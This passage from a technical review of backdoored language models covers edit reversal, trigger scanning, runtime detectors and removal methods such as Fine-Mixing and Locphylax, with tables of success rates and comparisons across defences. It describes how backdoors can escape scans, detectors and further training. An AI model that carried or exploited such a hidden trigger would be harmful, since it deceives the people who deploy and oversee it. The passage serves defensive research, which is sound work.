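| GPT2-XL | 7.4 | 87.1 | 1.0 | 93.9 |
| GPT-J | 60.7 | 32.3 | 2.3 | 78.7 |
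| Llama-3-8B | 95.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.9 | 31.9 | 24.5 | 62.6 |

On GPT2-XL, the largest component pointed in almost the same direction as the edit (a cosine similarity of 0.98). On Llama-3 the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several components. Removing 15 components worked almost as well as removing the best number for each model, so a user wouldn't need to know the best number in advance. But a quarter of the edits on Qwen survived.

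Youssef and colleagues also trained models to predict the new answer an edit had inserted, using only the edited matrix. Accuracy for ROME edits was between 91% and 99%, and at least 87% for kinds of fact absent from the training examples. But they trained each model on 600 edited versions of the same matrix. To do the same, a user would have to know which matrix the attacker edited and how, and would probably need clean weights to make the examples.

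The same method may undo many different edits. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, trained a single mask that switches off some of the edited weights. It reversed 80% of the ROME and MEMIT edits used to train it and over 70% of new ones. They conclude that these edits suppress the old knowledge without overwriting it, which would explain why the original answers can return.

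A model may also contain edits the user wants to keep, such as corrections of outdated facts. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) weakens only the parts of the large components that matter for selected facts. In GPT2-XL edited with ROME, 74% of the edits meant to be kept still gave the same output, compared with 21% when the large components were removed entirely.

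The user has to tell this method which facts to reverse. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) offers a way to identify them from the probabilities a model gives to possible next words. The ten highest probabilities work nearly as well as the top 1,000, with F1 scores differing by less than five points in 19 of 20 comparisons. But the user still needs a list of facts to examine, which Youssef and colleagues consider highly impractical. For a backdoor, the equivalent would be a list of possible triggers.

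These accuracies were measured on edited facts and may not hold for backdoors. BadEdit's change combines many keys, so it can occupy many more components than one edited fact. Youssef and colleagues report that their reversal method also works on MEMIT and on batches of edits, so BadEdit would be a natural next test. A backdoor trained into all of a model's weights is harder to remove this way because it may not be concentrated in a few large components.

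### Scanning the vocabulary for triggers

Kurita and colleagues propose a way to search for the backdoor without a trusted copy of the weights. The user inserts each word in the model's vocabulary into a sample of texts, records how often the word flips the label, and plots this rate against the word's frequency in a large collection of books.

The flip rate alone would not be enough to identify a trigger, because "excellent" can also change the answer of a sentiment model without a backdoor. But words that have that much effect on a clean model are usually fairly common, so a rare word that flips most labels is suspicious. On sentiment and toxicity, the triggers formed a clear cluster in the part of the plot for rare words with high flip rates.

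In spam detection, the triggers were harder to distinguish from other words because the backdoor was weaker. Kurita and colleagues point out that the scan's effectiveness depends on how effective the triggers are, so a backdoor that works on a minority of inputs could escape detection and still be useful to an attacker.

The scan also relies on the trigger being a single word. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so testing each on 100 texts takes 3 million classifications, which is feasible. Testing all of the roughly 900 million ordered pairs of entries would take 90 billion. Kurita and colleagues expected triggers of several words to require better methods, and Cui and colleagues later used triggers of 3 to 15 tokens.

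Backdoors are harder to find in generative models than in classifiers. The user can check each of a classifier's labels in turn, but a generative model can produce any text, so the user would also have to guess which output the attacker wanted.

### Watching inputs while the model runs

A user can also leave the backdoor in place and try to detect the inputs that activate it. One detector, BadActs, looks for unusual activity inside the model. When Cui and colleagues tested it on their P-Trojan backdoor in Qwen2.5-1.5B, it flagged 99% of the triggered inputs but also 10% of the clean ones.

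How useful this is depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 contains the trigger and the user processes 100,000 inputs. Of the 100 triggered inputs, the detector catches 99. Of the 99,900 clean inputs, it flags 9,990. Only 99 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about 1%. In general,

share of alarms that are real = p·t ÷ (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of inputs with the trigger, t is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. If f were 0.1% instead of 10%, about half of the alarms would be real. The same would be true of the existing detector if 1 input in 10 contained the trigger, as might happen when someone investigates a suspected attack. For everyday use, a 10% false alarm rate is tolerable only if an alarm leads to something cheap, such as a second opinion from another model.

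A detector can have a good overall score and still miss most triggered inputs when its false alarm rate is kept low. In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues tested BEAT on EmbedX, a backdoor that changes classification labels. BEAT measures how an input affects the model's response to a request it would normally refuse. In the best of six tests, a triggered input had a 92.6% chance of scoring higher than a clean one. But when they set the threshold so that 5% of clean inputs raised an alarm, BEAT caught only 1% of the triggered inputs. Evidently, a small group of clean inputs had scored higher than nearly all the triggered ones.

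BEAT's original paper reported a score of 99.6% on backdoors that stop a model from refusing. EmbedX would not be expected to affect refusals, so Li and colleagues attribute BEAT's failure on EmbedX to a mismatch between the detector's assumption and the attack.

### Removing an unknown backdoor

Raising the learning rate requires only the user's own data, but on BERT it lowered accuracy somewhat and only weakened the RIPPLES attack. It also isn't always possible. On the spam data, Kurita and colleagues found that training broke down at any learning rate above 2 × 10⁻⁵, the rate they were already using.

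Lin and colleagues compared plain clean training with four other treatments on their nine backdoored models. The table gives the attack success rate (%) after each treatment, averaged over the three triggers, and the lowest and highest of the nine results.

| Treatment | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 95.0 | 99.3 | 88.4–100 |
| Clean training | 41.5 | 90.3 | 89.6 | 1.6–100 |
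| Distillation | 60.1 | 55.3 | 89.3 | 1.0–98.0 |
| Defensive backdoor (PDB) | 39.9 | 18.1 | 39.0 | 3.6–100 |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.7 | 27.5 | 9.4 | 1.3–52.5 |
| Locphylax | 5.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 0–9.2 |

In distillation, the user fine-tunes one copy of the model on clean data and then trains the suspect model to match that copy's attention patterns. The fine-tuned copy may still have the backdoor, which could be why distillation did little better than clean training. In PDB, the user adds their own backdoor, meant to suppress the attacker's.

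Fine-Mixing needs a trusted copy of the pre-trained model. The user replaces some of the suspect weights with clean ones, resets word vectors that look suspicious, and fine-tunes the result on a small clean dataset. In the earlier memory example, the attacker added v k_tᵀ to a clean matrix to store the value v. If the user takes a random half of the entries from the clean matrix, only about half of v remains on average. This damages the backdoor whether or not the backdoor's gradient conflicts with that of clean training, and fine-tuning can then restore the model's performance on the task.

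Locphylax, Lin and colleagues' method, needs clean data but no trusted copy of the model. The user first adds two backdoors to the suspect model, with known triggers and a fixed answer, "What can I say". An extra term in the loss pulls the last-layer representations of inputs with these two triggers together. In Lin and colleagues' example, inputs with the attacker's trigger moved into the same cluster, even though the user had never seen that trigger, and the model began to give them the same fixed answer. The user then trains the model to respond normally to the known triggers. Because the model now treats the attacker's trigger much like the known ones, this training also corrects its response to the attacker's trigger.

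Lin and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation by disabling single attention heads, the units that choose which words a layer combines. Before they added the new backdoors to Qwen, disabling one head in the most important layers cut the attacker's success rate by 40% on average. Afterwards, disabling one cut the rate by 94%, and the most important layer was layer 4, where the new backdoors were, instead of layer 18. The attacker's backdoor apparently now depended on the same parts of the model as the user's backdoors.

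The treatment did almost no measurable harm. Clean accuracy was at most 0.4 points below the best competing treatment, and the average score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was about half a point higher than before. Lin and colleagues exaggerate the method's lead. They claim a lead of 28.1% to 69.3% over existing methods in their abstract, but in their results Fine-Mixing is only about 14 points behind on average.

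Locphylax was also tested on BadEdit with news stories and on backdoors created through preference tuning, where a reported 0% to 8.25% of the attacks still worked. The BadEdit figures have to be compared with the success rate before the defense was applied, because on several newer models the edit barely worked to begin with.

These results are the best of any removal method covered here, but the tests included no attack designed to survive further training, such as RIPPLES, layerwise poisoning or P-Trojan. In the main tests, the backdoor affected film reviews, and the user had clean film reviews to use in removing it. Someone who downloads a general-purpose model doesn't know which task the attacker chose.

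### Do defences carry over to other attacks?

For their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues designed five tests, each pairing a defence with an attack it wasn't built for, on models with 1 to 4 billion weights. BackdoorUnalign is a trained backdoor that makes a model answer requests it should refuse. LoRATK hides a backdoor in a LoRA adapter that users merge into their own model. EmbedX ties its triggers to vectors in the vocabulary table.

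| Defence | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Antidote, which prunes weights | BackdoorUnalign | Success fell on one of five models (84% to 44%) and rose on three |
| Safe LoRA, which corrects suspicious adapter layers | BackdoorUnalign | Success fell by 8 to 26 points on four of five models |
| Safe LoRA | LoRATK | Success fell by at most 4 points, leaving 87% to 93% |
| BEAT, the detector | BackdoorUnalign | Caught at most 2% of triggered inputs with 5% false alarms |
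| Three methods that harden a model in advance | EmbedX | Success stayed at 98% to 100% |

Pruning did the most harm. On the 3-billion-weight Llama without instruction tuning, it raised the attack's success rate from 64% to 98% with the trigger and from 4% to 88% without it, so the pruned model usually behaved badly even without the trigger. The hardening methods do little for someone who downloads a poisoned model, because the publisher has to apply them before the attack.

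Some of the smaller improvements may be due to chance. The BackdoorUnalign tests used only 50 prompts, so each prompt counts for two percentage points. The same Llama model's starting rate was 96%, 64% and 74% in three of the survey's experiments. With differences that large, Safe LoRA's 12-point reduction on this model isn't convincing.

Whether a defense works also depends on where the backdoor is stored. Safe LoRA eliminated EmbedX in one of six tests, but in three it left the attack's success rate at or just below 100%. Li and colleagues explain that Safe LoRA corrects adapter weights but doesn't change the vocabulary table, where EmbedX is stored. Fine-Mixing checks that table, so it might do better, but the survey didn't test it.

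Pruning with Antidote substantially lowered EmbedX's success rate in only two of nine tests, both on Qwen. In one of them, on DBpedia, the rate fell by 55 points, but accuracy on clean texts also fell, from 48.0% to 37.5%. Li and colleagues suspect that pruning had simply made the model worse at producing any particular answer.

How well a defence works can depend on how the user fine-tunes the model, even when the defence was built for that particular attack. Obliviate targets the task-independent backdoors of Shen and colleagues and of Zhang, Xiao and colleagues. Li and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned RoBERTa models using either LoRA or adapters (small added layers). Without Obliviate, the backdoors still had success rates of 99.7% to 100%. With it, the rates were 4.0% to 43.3% for adapters and 10.3% to 100% for LoRA. Obliviate also reduced accuracy on clean inputs by up to 4.3 points.

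None of the five paired tests included BadEdit, so they don't show whether a user could remove an edited backdoor with these methods.

### What a credible claim has to report

Many disagreements about persistence and removal come from missing measurements. Anyone who claims that a backdoor survived fine-tuning, or that a defence removed it, should report:

- Success rates with and without the trigger, before and after the treatment. The report should also say whether the count includes inputs that already had the target label.
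- The same rates for a model that never had a backdoor and went through the same training.
- Results at several learning rates, up to the point where clean accuracy begins to suffer.
- Results for both full fine-tuning and LoRA.
- Results after training on unrelated tasks, both with and without clean examples of the attacked task mixed in.
- Clean accuracy on the attacked task and on unrelated ones, because a broken model can look like a cured one.
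- The number of test inputs and training runs. Even zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

Li and colleagues recommend adding tests on several model families and sizes, with and without instruction tuning, because results from one model often did not hold for another. They also want researchers to test defences against attackers who know how the defence works. Testing Locphylax on P-Trojan would be a useful first step.
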